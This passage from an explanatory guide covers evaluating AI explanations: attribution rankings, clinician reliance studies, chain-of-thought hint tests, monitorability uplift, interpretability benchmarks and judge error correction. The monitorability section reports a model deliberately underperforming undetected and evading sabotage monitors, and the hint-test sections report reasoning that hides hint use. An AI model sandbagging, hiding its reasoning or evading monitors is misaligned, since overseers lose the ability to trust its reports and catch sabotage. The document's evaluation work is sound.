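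The type of data also affects how methods rank. LIME, a method that fits a simple model around a single input, had the worst average rank for faithfulness on images and, narrowly, the best on point clouds. Klein and colleagues found that, within one type of data, rankings mostly carried over across datasets and model designs. Expected Gradients ranked consistently well for faithfulness and stability, although it came last for brevity on images.

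Other image studies found less consistent rankings. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) compared eight methods on six model designs and four datasets, and found that rankings could differ between settings. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) found that most metrics ranked methods inconsistently from image to image, and that no metric was the most consistent on every dataset. LATEC's rankings may look steadier partly because Klein and colleagues combined many scores before ranking the methods.

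The 2024 study found that rankings of explanation methods were very consistent across stages of the same training run. This is useful to a project that develops one model over several years, since the best explanation method for an early version will probably still be among the best later, although the scores themselves may change.

The skin-lesion team should therefore not pick a heat-map method just because it leads a published ranking. The 2022 study recommends piloting methods with many metrics on a small number of the project's own images, then comparing the best few methods more closely. The team also should not use LATEC's results to set targets. Klein and colleagues compare ranks because the raw scores have "no semantic meaning", and a method ranked first among 17 may still not be faithful or stable enough for a clinic.

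## Whether an explanation helps the person using it

A stable, brief and faithful heat map may still be useless to a doctor. In the invented skin-lesion project, a map that highlights the ruler helps the developers find a fault. A general practitioner deciding whether to refer a patient might learn more from a sentence about the lesion's border, and the patient can't do much with either the map or the sentence. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, ask what an explanation must enable a clinician, patient or healthcare organisation "to understand and do". A KPI for usefulness therefore has to specify the person and the task as well as the explanation.

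It also has to name the benefit. There are four common candidates, which are easy to confuse:

- Satisfaction is how clear, helpful or trustworthy users say the explanation is. AITHENA's target, that 60% of users find the interface helpful, belongs here.
- Simulatability is how well someone who has the explanation can predict the model's behaviour.
- Appropriate reliance means accepting the system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.
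- Joint decision quality is how good the final decisions are, for example the share of correct diagnoses that doctors make with the app's help.

### More trust and the same diagnoses

Suppose two groups of dermatologists each diagnose 1,000 phone photographs as malignant or benign. Both groups see an app's advice, which is right for 820 photographs, and one group also sees heat maps.

| | Advice only | Advice and heat map |
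|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| Right advice accepted (out of 820) | 750 | 790 |
| Wrong advice accepted (out of 180) | 100 | 140 |
| All advice accepted (out of 1,000) | 850 | 930 |
| Correct final diagnoses | 830 | 830 |

The heat maps raise trust and acceptance, but they lead to as many new mistakes as they prevent, 40 of each. A project that reported only the first or the fourth row would claim success. Patients could even be worse off if the new mistakes are mostly missed cancers and the prevented ones would mostly have been false alarms.

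Acceptance also includes cases where the advice made no difference. To exclude these, researchers ask people to decide alone first, then show them the advice and let them change their minds. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used this procedure. Two of the measures they describe are:

relative AI reliance = wrong first decisions that the person corrected ÷ cases where only the AI was right

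relative self-reliance = right first decisions that the person kept ÷ cases where only the person was right

In the example, both groups' first diagnoses matched the app's right advice in 700 cases and its wrong advice in 70. That leaves 120 cases where only the app was right and 110 where only the dermatologist was. Dermatologists without heat maps corrected their wrong diagnosis in 50 of the 120 cases (42%) and kept their right one in 80 of the 110 (73%). Those with heat maps corrected 90 (75%) and kept 40 (36%). The group with heat maps was more willing to switch but no better at telling when it should.

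The dermatologists made 810 correct diagnoses on their own, and the app made 820 on its own. If the dermatologists had always known whether to trust their own diagnosis or the app's, they would have made 930. An explanation should help them get closer to that figure.

### Predicting what the model will do

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested whether five explanation methods improve simulatability. The participants were 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

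The students predicted the model's answers twice, first without explanations and then with them. In one version, they studied 16 examples and then predicted the model's answers for new cases. In the other, they saw a case and the model's answer, and predicted whether an edit to the case would change that answer.

In the test with new cases, the researchers provided explanations only for the study examples, so the explanations could not give away the answers. They also made sure the model was wrong on half of the cases, so students could not score well just by working out the correct answers themselves.

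Across 2,166 responses, only two of 20 overlapping comparisons showed a significant improvement, and chance alone would produce about one. LIME raised accuracy on the income task by about 11 percentage points, with a margin of error of almost nine points. A method that compares each case with a typical example raised accuracy on edited cases by about ten points, with a similar margin. The margins are also too wide to rule out that the other methods helped.

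The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's answer. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions. A combination of four methods received some of the highest ratings but had no clear effect on the accuracy of the students' predictions.

Even real gains in simulatability may not lead to better decisions. For *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two or eight features of each apartment, and only some participants saw its formula. All versions gave the same predictions for almost all the apartments, so any difference in participants' behaviour came from the presentation.

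In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the formula with two features were best at predicting the model's answers. They didn't follow the model more closely than people who saw eight features and no formula, although following it would have made their estimates more accurate. They reported slightly more confidence in the model.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see this in the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not see the formula. The second experiment, with lower prices, had the same result.

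Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, they added a note pointing out unusual apartments, and the difference almost disappeared. People who saw the formula also corrected the model better in the third experiment, where everyone made their own estimates before seeing the model.

### When the person and the AI are equally good

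*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that in most experiments where explanations seemed to improve people's decisions, the AI alone was more accurate than the people it advised. In one study on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with help from an AI that gave explanations, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that makes people agree with such an AI more often will improve their results, even if they learn nothing about when it is wrong.

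The researchers therefore ran experiments in which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. They recruited 1,626 people online and ended up with about 100 in each condition. The tasks were to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, and to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test.

On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%. Those who also saw the words that had most influenced the AI reached 88%. Explanations brought no significant gain on the other tasks either. They often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

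Explanations written by a person did not help significantly more, although users liked them. On beer reviews, 70% of users who saw these explanations found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of users who saw only the AI's confidence.

### Studies with doctors

The participants in these experiments were students and online workers. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly divided 101 US radiologists into four groups, which diagnosed the same 20 cases. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers from GPT-4, by then an old language model. One of them saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw a list of five possible diagnoses, and the third saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

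Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the brief answer. The 7.2-point difference is the better measure of what the explanation added, and its 95% interval runs from 0.3 to 14.2 points.

Some of the 7.2-point advantage probably came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also raised its correct diagnoses from 15 to 16 out of 20. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted statistically for this difference in accuracy. It was not significant when they included only cases on which the AI had done equally well in every format, although this left fewer cases.

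Spitzer and colleagues think the step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists judge whether the AI was right. Their figures support this only in comparison with the list of five diagnoses. Radiologists followed wrong advice in 30% of cases when they saw the reasoning, compared with 63% to 80% when they saw the list. Those who saw the brief answer followed wrong advice about as often as the reasoning group (25% to 31%). The reasoning group differed from them mainly in accepting right advice more often. All the groups found the AI about equally helpful, and all were less accurate than the AI alone.

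A study with 76 dermatologists is closer to the skin-lesion project. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) showed each dermatologist 16 pictures with an AI's diagnosis, and later the same pictures with an explanation added. The explanation named the visual features behind the diagnosis and marked where they were. Average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a gain of less than half a picture out of 16 per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

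All the doctors saw the explanations second, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the pictures again. Chanda and colleagues reply that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, though the evidence for this comes from radiology. A control group that saw the pictures twice without explanations would have shown how much of the gain came from repetition.

A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reports mostly positive results. Doctors' trust or confidence rose in 24 of 33 assessments, and diagnostic performance improved in 23 of the 34 studies that measured effects on decisions. But these counts give small and large studies the same weight and leave out the size of the gain. In one of the positive examples, neurosurgical diagnostic performance rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with an AI that included explanations,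 but the AI's advice alone might have produced this gain.

### Why the results conflict

Part of the disagreement between these studies comes from whether the people or the AI were more accurate when working alone. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study were less accurate than the AI, so they gained from accepting more of its advice. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, people and the AI were about equally accurate, so the benefits of accepting more advice roughly cancelled out the harm.

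Results also depend on which cases the AI gets wrong. For book reviews, most of its mistakes were easy to spot, and explanations of its answers made participants about 5% more accurate on the reviews it got wrong. For beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made participants less accurate when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to be careful from seeing obvious mistakes.

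Raees and Papangelis report that people with little expertise tend to rely on AI more as a task gets harder. This makes it risky to apply findings from novices to professionals, and 20 of the 22 experiments in their review used novices. But experience does not always affect how much people benefit. Chanda and colleagues found no link between dermatologists' years of experience and how much they benefited, although in their earlier study, those who used a dermatoscope (a skin magnifier) more regularly benefited more.

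Working conditions may also affect whether explanations help. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which explanations helped clinicians accept correct recommendations and reject wrong ones. It also includes studies linking reliance on AI to over-reliance or bias, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or doctors were short of time.

### Designing a study for a KPI

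The skin-lesion team wants to know what the heat maps add to the app's advice. Its control group should therefore see the same diagnoses and confidence scores from the same classifier, without the maps. Comparison with a group that had no AI would measure the effect of the whole app, not of the maps alone. The team should assign dermatologists to the groups at random.

A third group could receive heat maps that belong to other patients. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* used a similar check, giving clinicians scrambled explanations in ten cases without telling them. If the wrong maps raise acceptance as much as the right ones, dermatologists are reacting to the presence of a map and not to its content. The team would need ethical approval and should use old photographs so that no patient is at risk.

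The test also needs enough cases where the app is wrong. A random set of 40 photographs would contain only about seven, so the team could choose 28 that the app gets right and 12 that it gets wrong. To estimate accuracy in ordinary use, it then restores the usual proportions:

accuracy in use = 0.82 × accuracy when the app is right + 0.18 × accuracy when it is wrong

The team should not reveal the correct answers during the test, or the dermatologists will notice the extra mistakes and become more suspicious than usual.

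Asking dermatologists to decide before they see the advice lets researchers measure both kinds of reliance, but it may also make the dermatologists better at spotting mistakes, as it seems to have done with the apartments. If the real app shows its advice immediately, the main test should too. The share of right advice accepted and the share of wrong advice rejected can then replace the two reliance measures.

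The team has to name one primary outcome before it collects any data, preferably in a public registration. Otherwise it could measure trust, speed, acceptance and accuracy and report whichever improved. Correct final diagnoses would be a sensible primary outcome, with the share of the app's wrong advice that users reject as a guard indicator. Trust is a poor target because more trust is good only when the app is reliable.

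The number of participants depends on how much dermatologists differ from one another. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, a common rule of thumb is:

participants per group = 16 × (standard deviation of their scores ÷ difference to detect)²

Spitzer and colleagues' results imply a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points between radiologists. If dermatologists vary as much, the hospitals would need 16 × (12 ÷ 5)², or about 92 dermatologists per group, to detect a gain of five points. With 23 per group, they could reliably detect only a gain of about ten points. Showing each dermatologist more photographs helps a little, but 40 answers from one person provide less information than single answers from 40 people.

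Few projects can recruit 184 dermatologists. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) studied explanations in pregnancy scans with ten sonographers. A crossover design needs fewer people because each dermatologist diagnoses some photographs with heat maps and others without, acting as their own control. Researchers should randomize the order and which photographs come with maps. But what dermatologists learn from the maps may affect how they judge later photographs.

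A reasonable KPI would be that, by month 36, dermatologists make more correct diagnoses with heat maps than without, with the whole 95% interval for the gain above zero. The share of wrong advice they reject should also be no lower with heat maps than without, apart from a small margin that the team sets in advance. Afterwards, the team could interview a dozen participants about cases in which they accepted wrong advice. Some might say they never looked at the map and others that it convinced them, and these problems would call for different changes to the app.

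### Cheaper substitutes

Developers may release a new version every month, and they can't run a trial with dermatologists each time. The cost of a trial depends mainly on who takes part. Bansal and colleagues paid participants in the review tasks an average of $3.35 for about 13 minutes, so paying two groups of 100 at that rate would cost under $700. Specialists are harder to recruit and usually much more expensive, although Chanda and colleagues' dermatologists took part in return for being credited as collaborators.

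A proxy task can save money because it is easier to run than the real task and is supposed to predict its result. A common one is asking people to guess the model's answer. The evidence for such proxies is poor. In the apartment experiments, the people who were best at guessing the model's answers were no better at using it, and worse at correcting its mistake than people who saw no formula. Ratings are even cheaper to collect, but they didn't predict simulatability in Hase and Bansal's study or better decisions in the study by Bansal and colleagues.

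A team can also test explanations on a program instead of people, as *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) proposes. The skin-lesion team could train a program to predict from the heat map and the app's advice whether the advice is wrong. If the program does no better with the maps than without them, the maps may contain little that would help a dermatologist, and the team could drop that version before paying anyone to test it. If the program does better with the maps, that is weaker evidence that they would help, because it might use faint patterns that no dermatologist would notice, and it isn't subject to the time pressure or false reassurance that can lead people to accept wrong advice.

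A team can check a proxy in its first full study by testing several kinds of explanation with both the proxy and real diagnoses. If both rank the explanations in the same order, that is some evidence for the proxy, though with three explanations the rankings would match by chance one time in six. The team could then use the proxy to screen monthly releases, and repeat the full study before the final report or whenever the explanations, the advice screen or the app's typical mistakes change substantially.

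## Explanations of and by language models

The radiologists who did best in Spitzer and colleagues' trial had read step-by-step reasoning that GPT-4 wrote. The researchers measured whether this text helped the radiologists, but not whether it described how GPT-4 had reached its diagnoses, which is harder to determine for a language model than for a classifier with a heat map.

Most faithfulness measures track the score that a classifier gives to one of a few fixed answers. A language model instead produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the earlier ones. In a reply of 200 tokens, the heat map for the fifth token may be very different from the one for the fiftieth. Testers also can't just delete a sentence from the question and check whether the reply changes, because two replies can differ in every word and still give the same advice.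 Agents are even harder to test. An agent may open a file because of something it read 30 steps earlier, and a test that alters only its current input would miss that reason.

In the 2024 call on CORDIS, the Commission concedes that explaining the outputs of generative AI is "normally not possible with current explainable AI methods". Researchers do have some tests, but these apply to three different things that people call explanations:

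- Reasoning text, or chain of thought, is what a model writes before it gives its answer.
- A retrospective account is what the model replies when a user asks afterwards why it gave that answer.
- An internal account is what researchers work out from the numbers inside the model.

The easiest explanation to get is the one a language model gives after it has answered. The model writes this explanation as new text, and nothing guarantees that it matches the computation that produced the answer. Suppose a hospital chatbot recommends seeing a doctor and, when asked why, cites the size of the lesion. The project team can test this explanation by changing the size in the question and checking whether the advice changes. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with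 each other, not how it works inside. For many users, though, an explanation is useful if it correctly predicts what the chatbot will do next time.

### The hint test

The best-known test of reasoning text works like this:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, but add a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is B".
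3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the reasoning text acknowledges the hint.

acknowledgment rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switched answers

According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When the researchers trained models in a way that made them exploit hints more often, the models acknowledged this less than 2% of the time.

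Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Claude Sonnet 4, another language model, judged the reasoning texts. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a poor predictor of the rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice Chen and colleagues' figure. Young suggests that the difference is due to more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a more generous judge. The higher score doesn't establish that reasoning texts became more honest between 2025 and 2026.

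The rate also leaves out how often a model follows hints. Readers can calculate this from the counts in Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), for the five kinds of hint that consist of added text, which together cover 2,490 hinted questions per model.

| Model | Switched to the hinted answer | Acknowledgment rate | Switched without acknowledging the hint |
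|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,193 | 74.8% | 301 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 554 | 73.1% | 149 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1,308 | 68.3% | 415 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 612 | 39.7% | 369 |

DeepSeek-R1 and MiniMax-M2.5 have nearly the same rate, but DeepSeek-R1 silently followed twice as many hints. Seed-1.6-Flash has by far the worst rate of the four, yet it silently followed hints less often than Qwen3.5-27B. The last column is probably more useful to someone who relies on the answers.

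Users often see only the final answer. A cruder keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young takes this to mean that models suppress the information. Alternatively, the final answer to a multiple-choice question may be too short to include reasons. Either way, a KPI has to specify whether the team scores the reasoning text or the final answer.

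### What the hint test misses

Models can change their answers after a harmless rewording, and some of these changes will be to the hinted option by chance. The test then counts the reasoning as unfaithful for not mentioning a hint that had no effect. A control question with an irrelevant sentence in place of the hint would show how common this is.

A reasoning text that leaves out the hint may also be incomplete rather than false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran the hint test on three small models and found that it classed at least 80% of the reasoning texts as unfaithful. When they replaced these texts with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% in one, so the models had been using the texts even though they didn't mention the hint. A further analysis showed that a hint can influence the answer partly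 through reasoning that doesn't mention it, which could happen if the text lists only the arguments for the hinted answer.

Zaman and Srivastava's other argument is weaker. When they had the model Gemma write 16 reasoning texts per question, at least one mentioned the professor's hint in nearly 90% of cases. They take this as a sign that the texts are incomplete. But if each text independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 texts would reach 89% (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89), and a user who read only one would still miss the hint most of the time. When the hint was a data tag or a marked answer, extra texts hardly helped.

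The hint test also covers only influences that the tester planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions that arise without hints, for example when a model gives the same answer to two opposite questions and justifies each answer with different reasoning. It finds that models trained to reason at length are more faithful, but not entirely so.

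Other tests alter the reasoning text itself. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) cuts the text short or inserts mistakes. If the answer stays the same, the model may have settled on it before writing the reasons. Later research, summarised in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), found that models often keep writing long after their answer is fixed. Testers can also paraphrase the text. If this makes the model's answers worse, the exact wording may have carried information that a human reader cannot see. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, conclude that no single test catches every kind of failure and recommend that developers report a set of tests.

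### Monitorability

An incomplete reasoning text can still be useful to someone who is watching for trouble. Monitorability is how well a monitor, which may be a person or a program, can detect a particular behaviour by reading the text. One way to measure its value is the uplift:

uplift = detection rate with the reasoning text − detection rate without it

Suppose a team stages 100 attempts at sabotage. A monitor that sees only the agent's actions catches 60, and one that also reads the reasoning catches 85 with no more false alarms, an uplift of 25 percentage points. The uplift depends on what the first monitor sees. Davies and Bearman recommend a comparison with the actions alone, while *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) defines uplift relative to the prompt alone, which should be easier to improve on. Uplift can also fall for a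 good reason, such as better monitoring of actions, which leaves less for the reasoning to add.

Monitorability can get worse from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which the company released on 3 September, reports lower monitorability than for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can control its reasoning text better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

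OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no evidence of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text, and its other evaluations suggest that Astra violates safety restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. If the monitor relied on the reasoning text, though, Astra may have received fewer flags partly because that text reveals less. A project that counts flags should therefore also stage a known number of violations and report how many its monitor catches.

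Gemini 4 Argon is another case like Astra. Davies and Bearman quote Google DeepMind's statement that monitoring it is "more challenging compared to past models", although its reasoning remains legible. They propose five indicators, which are legibility, faithfulness, detection, uplift, and outside access to the reasoning text and relevant details of the model's design. None of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reports all five, but each indicator has been reported by at least one of them. Access matters most to a publicly funded project that builds on a commercial model. If the provider supplies only a summary of the reasoning, the team cannot run the hint test on the original.

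### Accounts from inside the model

Researchers can study a model's internal calculations instead of relying on its own words. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods for doing this.

Its first part concerns circuits. A circuit is a small part of the network that is supposed to do most of the work on a task, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The testers leave the circuit alone and replace the values in the rest of the network with those from a different sentence. They then calculate:

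circuit faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) ÷ (*m*(whole model) − *m*(nothing))

Here *m* is how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the one that fits the other sentence, and "nothing" means that the testers have replaced every part. If *m* is 4 for the whole model, −4 for nothing and 2 for the circuit, the result is 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75. The testers repeat this for circuits of different sizes and measure the average distance from 1. For the Mary and John task in the model Gemma-2, the best method had a distance of 0.03, compared with 0.69 for random circuits. For difficult school science questions in Llama-3.1, the best method had a distance of 0.18, compared with 0.74 for random circuits.

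The second part tests whether a method can find a particular concept in a model. When a model adds 17 and 25, for example, it might store the fact that it has to carry a one. The tester replaces the supposed carry with the corresponding value from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If the method has found the carry, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. No method did well on this task. Mueller and colleagues point out that the models may not store a carry at all, so a low score can mean either a poor method or a wrong guess about how the model works.

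The best results in this part came from a method that is given the concept in advance and learns to locate it. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's raw internal numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a program that rewrites those numbers as a combination of a few features out of thousands, in the hope that people can name each one.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), published a month earlier, introduced a benchmark for these programs. Developers had mostly judged them by how accurately they reproduce the original numbers with few active features. In theory, an autoencoder with unlimited features could do this perfectly using one feature at a time and still explain nothing. SAEBench therefore has eight metrics. In one, a language model describes a feature and then uses the description to predict which texts will activate it. In another, the tester tries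 to make the model say that Paris is in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French.

Karvonen and colleagues tested more than 200 sparse autoencoders and found that better scores on the traditional measures did not reliably lead to better scores on the others. The Matryoshka autoencoder did slightly worse on the traditional measures but much better at separating concepts. They acknowledge that simpler methods outperform autoencoders on several tasks. These findings and the result from Mueller and colleagues are a good reason not to accept "we will use sparse autoencoders" as evidence of explainability.

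Some of the weak results may reflect the methods available at the time. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that participants improved circuits by combining methods, and located concepts substantially better with more flexible, non-linear ones. However, a more flexible method may learn to calculate the concept itself instead of finding it in the model. Running the method on a scrambled model, as with heat maps, is a sensible check for this.

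Both benchmarks rank research methods on fairly small models, the largest with about nine billion parameters. The search for concepts also leaves out questions the model gets wrong, which are often the ones users want explained. A project can use the benchmarks to choose a method, but it still has to test the resulting explanations on its own system.

### Explaining what an agent does

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) introduced CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, which tests explanations of agents in a survival game. One agent looks for diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. Two agents may make the same move for different reasons, so general knowledge of the game is not enough to explain the move. The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with an agent, a situation and a question, such as why the agent crafted a pickaxe instead of a sword.

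A language model reads each explanation and derives five predictions of what the agent would do in altered situations. The testers then run the agent in those situations. Faithfulness is the share of correct predictions, which makes it a form of simulatability. The language model also rates how informative, relevant and fluent the explanation is. These are the results for the ten "why" questions:

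| Source of the explanation | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard with the raw output of explanation tools | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Language model that uses the tools without a fixed procedure | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Language model that also checks its claims | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The second system's explanations read very well, but only about 12 of 150 predictions (ten questions, three runs, five predictions each) came true, a score of 0.08. The clumsy dashboard did better. A true statement can still lead to a wrong prediction, so this score does not mean that 92% of the statements were false. The tests also differed between explanations, because the predictions came from the explanations themselves.

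The third system, which Kim and colleagues developed, breaks its draft into separate claims and tests doubtful ones by changing the situation and rerunning the agent. Simply asking the language model to reconsider its draft brought no improvement. With these checks, the system uses about 38,700 tokens per question, compared with 6,000 for the second system. The checks also resemble the benchmark's scoring procedure, which probably gives the system an advantage. The study had no human participants, so it remains unclear whether the system would help users understand the agents better.

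### Language models as judges

In CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, the language model's predictions are checked against the agent's behaviour, but the 0.90 for informativeness is only the language model's judgement. Hint tests usually depend on such judgements too, and Young shows how much they can differ. He scored the same 10,276 reasoning texts in two ways. The first was a keyword search, with a panel of three language models for texts where the search found nothing. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the answer depended on the hint.

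| Hint | Keywords and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor believes the answer is B | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| You chose B in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A data tag gives B as the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects B | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone gained unauthorised access to the answer key, and it is B | 88.4% | 79.4% |

For the professor's hint, Cohen's kappa was only 0.06. A mention of the professor was usually enough for the first method, whereas Sonnet also looked for signs that the professor's opinion had mattered. The choice of method also changed the ranking of the models, with Qwen3.5-27B first by one and seventh by the other. Young did not compare the methods with human labels, so his results don't show which is more accurate.

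Zaman and Srivastava did compare their judge with their own labels, and the two agreed 80% of the time. That sounds decent, but it can distort a low rate badly. Suppose 10% of texts acknowledge the hint and the judge is wrong about 20% of texts of either kind:

measured rate = 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 26%

If people label a random sample, the team can estimate both error rates and correct the result:

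corrected rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Here that gives (0.26 − 0.20) ÷ (0.80 − 0.20), or 10%. The correction is only as reliable as the sample, and the team has to repeat it whenever the judge, the judge's instructions or the chatbot changes.

For the hospital chatbot, the team could add "my neighbour, who is a nurse, thinks it's harmless" to 500 patient questions that call for a referral. The KPI could be the number of replies that drop the referral without mentioning the neighbour, with a target of reducing it from 60 in month 1 to at most 15 by month 36. The team would also ask each question with an irrelevant sentence instead, to see how often the advice changes anyway. A language model could sort the replies, and two clinicians would check every dropped referral and a random sample of the rest. The chatbot can meet the target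 by mentioning the neighbour or, better for the patient, by ignoring the neighbour's opinion.

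## Following progress over time

By month 36, the classifier in the invented skin-lesion project might get 82% of the phone photographs right, up from 74% in month 1. The hospitals may have made it more robust, but the score could also have risen through luck, a change in the test or a better general-purpose model to start from. Some test photographs may also have ended up in the training data, or the team may have learned how to raise this one score.

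### Chance in the choice of test cases

A test set is only a sample of the cases a system will meet. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* independent cases right, the 95% margin of error is about:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

For a robust accuracy of 74%, the margin of error is 0.9 percentage points with 10,000 pictures and 2.7 points with 1,000. Using ten times as many pictures therefore reduces the margin only to about a third.

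On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard of RobustBench, the top model is 0.61 points ahead of the same model with MeanSparse added. If each model had been tested on its own sample of 10,000 images, the margin of error for the difference would be √(0.87² + 0.87²), or about 1.2 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

But both models faced the same pictures, which allows a more precise, paired comparison. Pictures that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't help to decide which is better. Only the disagreements count. If the first model alone is right on *b* pictures and the second alone on *c*, then:

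difference = (*b* − *c*) ÷ *n*

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(*b* + *c*) ÷ *n*

The leaderboard lists only totals, so a reader can work out that *b* − *c* is 61 but not how large *b* and *c* are. If they were 181 and 120, the margin would be 0.34 points and the lead would be clear, but if they were 1,031 and 970, the margin would be 0.88 points and the lead could be luck. The two models differ only in the add-on, so they probably agree on most pictures. But the second model's score comes from a tailored test, so even a clear lead would be hard to interpret.

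The same method helps the hospitals. Suppose the month-12 version gets 77% of the 1,000 phone photographs right. It gets 70 right that the month-1 model got wrong, and 40 wrong that the month-1 model got right. The gain is 3 points, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. If the team knew only the two totals, the margin would be 3.8 points and they could not rule out chance. The team should therefore store each model's answer for every photograph along with the score.

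### Chance in training

Training the same model twice on the same data usually gives different scores, because training starts from random numbers and shows the examples in random order. Both depend on a starting value called the seed. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) trained each of their models 100 times and changed only the seed.

In Coakley and Gundersen's tests on CIFAR-10, the accuracy gap between a model's best and worst runs ranged from 1.0 to 3.2 points across five models. On photographs of flowers, with about 1,000 test pictures, the gap reached 9.0 points for one model. Small test sets widen the gap because each borderline picture counts for more. Models pretrained on other pictures varied by less than two points on the flowers, but they had little room to vary because they averaged 98% or more. Coakley and Gundersen found no reliable link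 between an image model's average accuracy and how much it varied. They measured ordinary accuracy, so scores under attack may vary by a different amount.

The runs of the most variable flower model had a standard deviation of 1.78 points. Two single runs of an unchanged method could easily differ by up to 4.9 points (1.96 × √2 × 1.78). If a team trained one model in month 1 and reported the best of ten in month 36, it could expect a gain of about 2.7 points even if the method had not improved (assuming a normal distribution).

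To avoid this, the team can train five models with each method, old and new, using seeds chosen in advance, and publish all ten scores. Comparing the averages reduces the margin from 4.9 to about 2.2 points. A project that claims to have found a better training method needs these repeated runs, but a hospital that only wants to know whether one trained model is better than another can use the paired comparison.

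### A corrected benchmark

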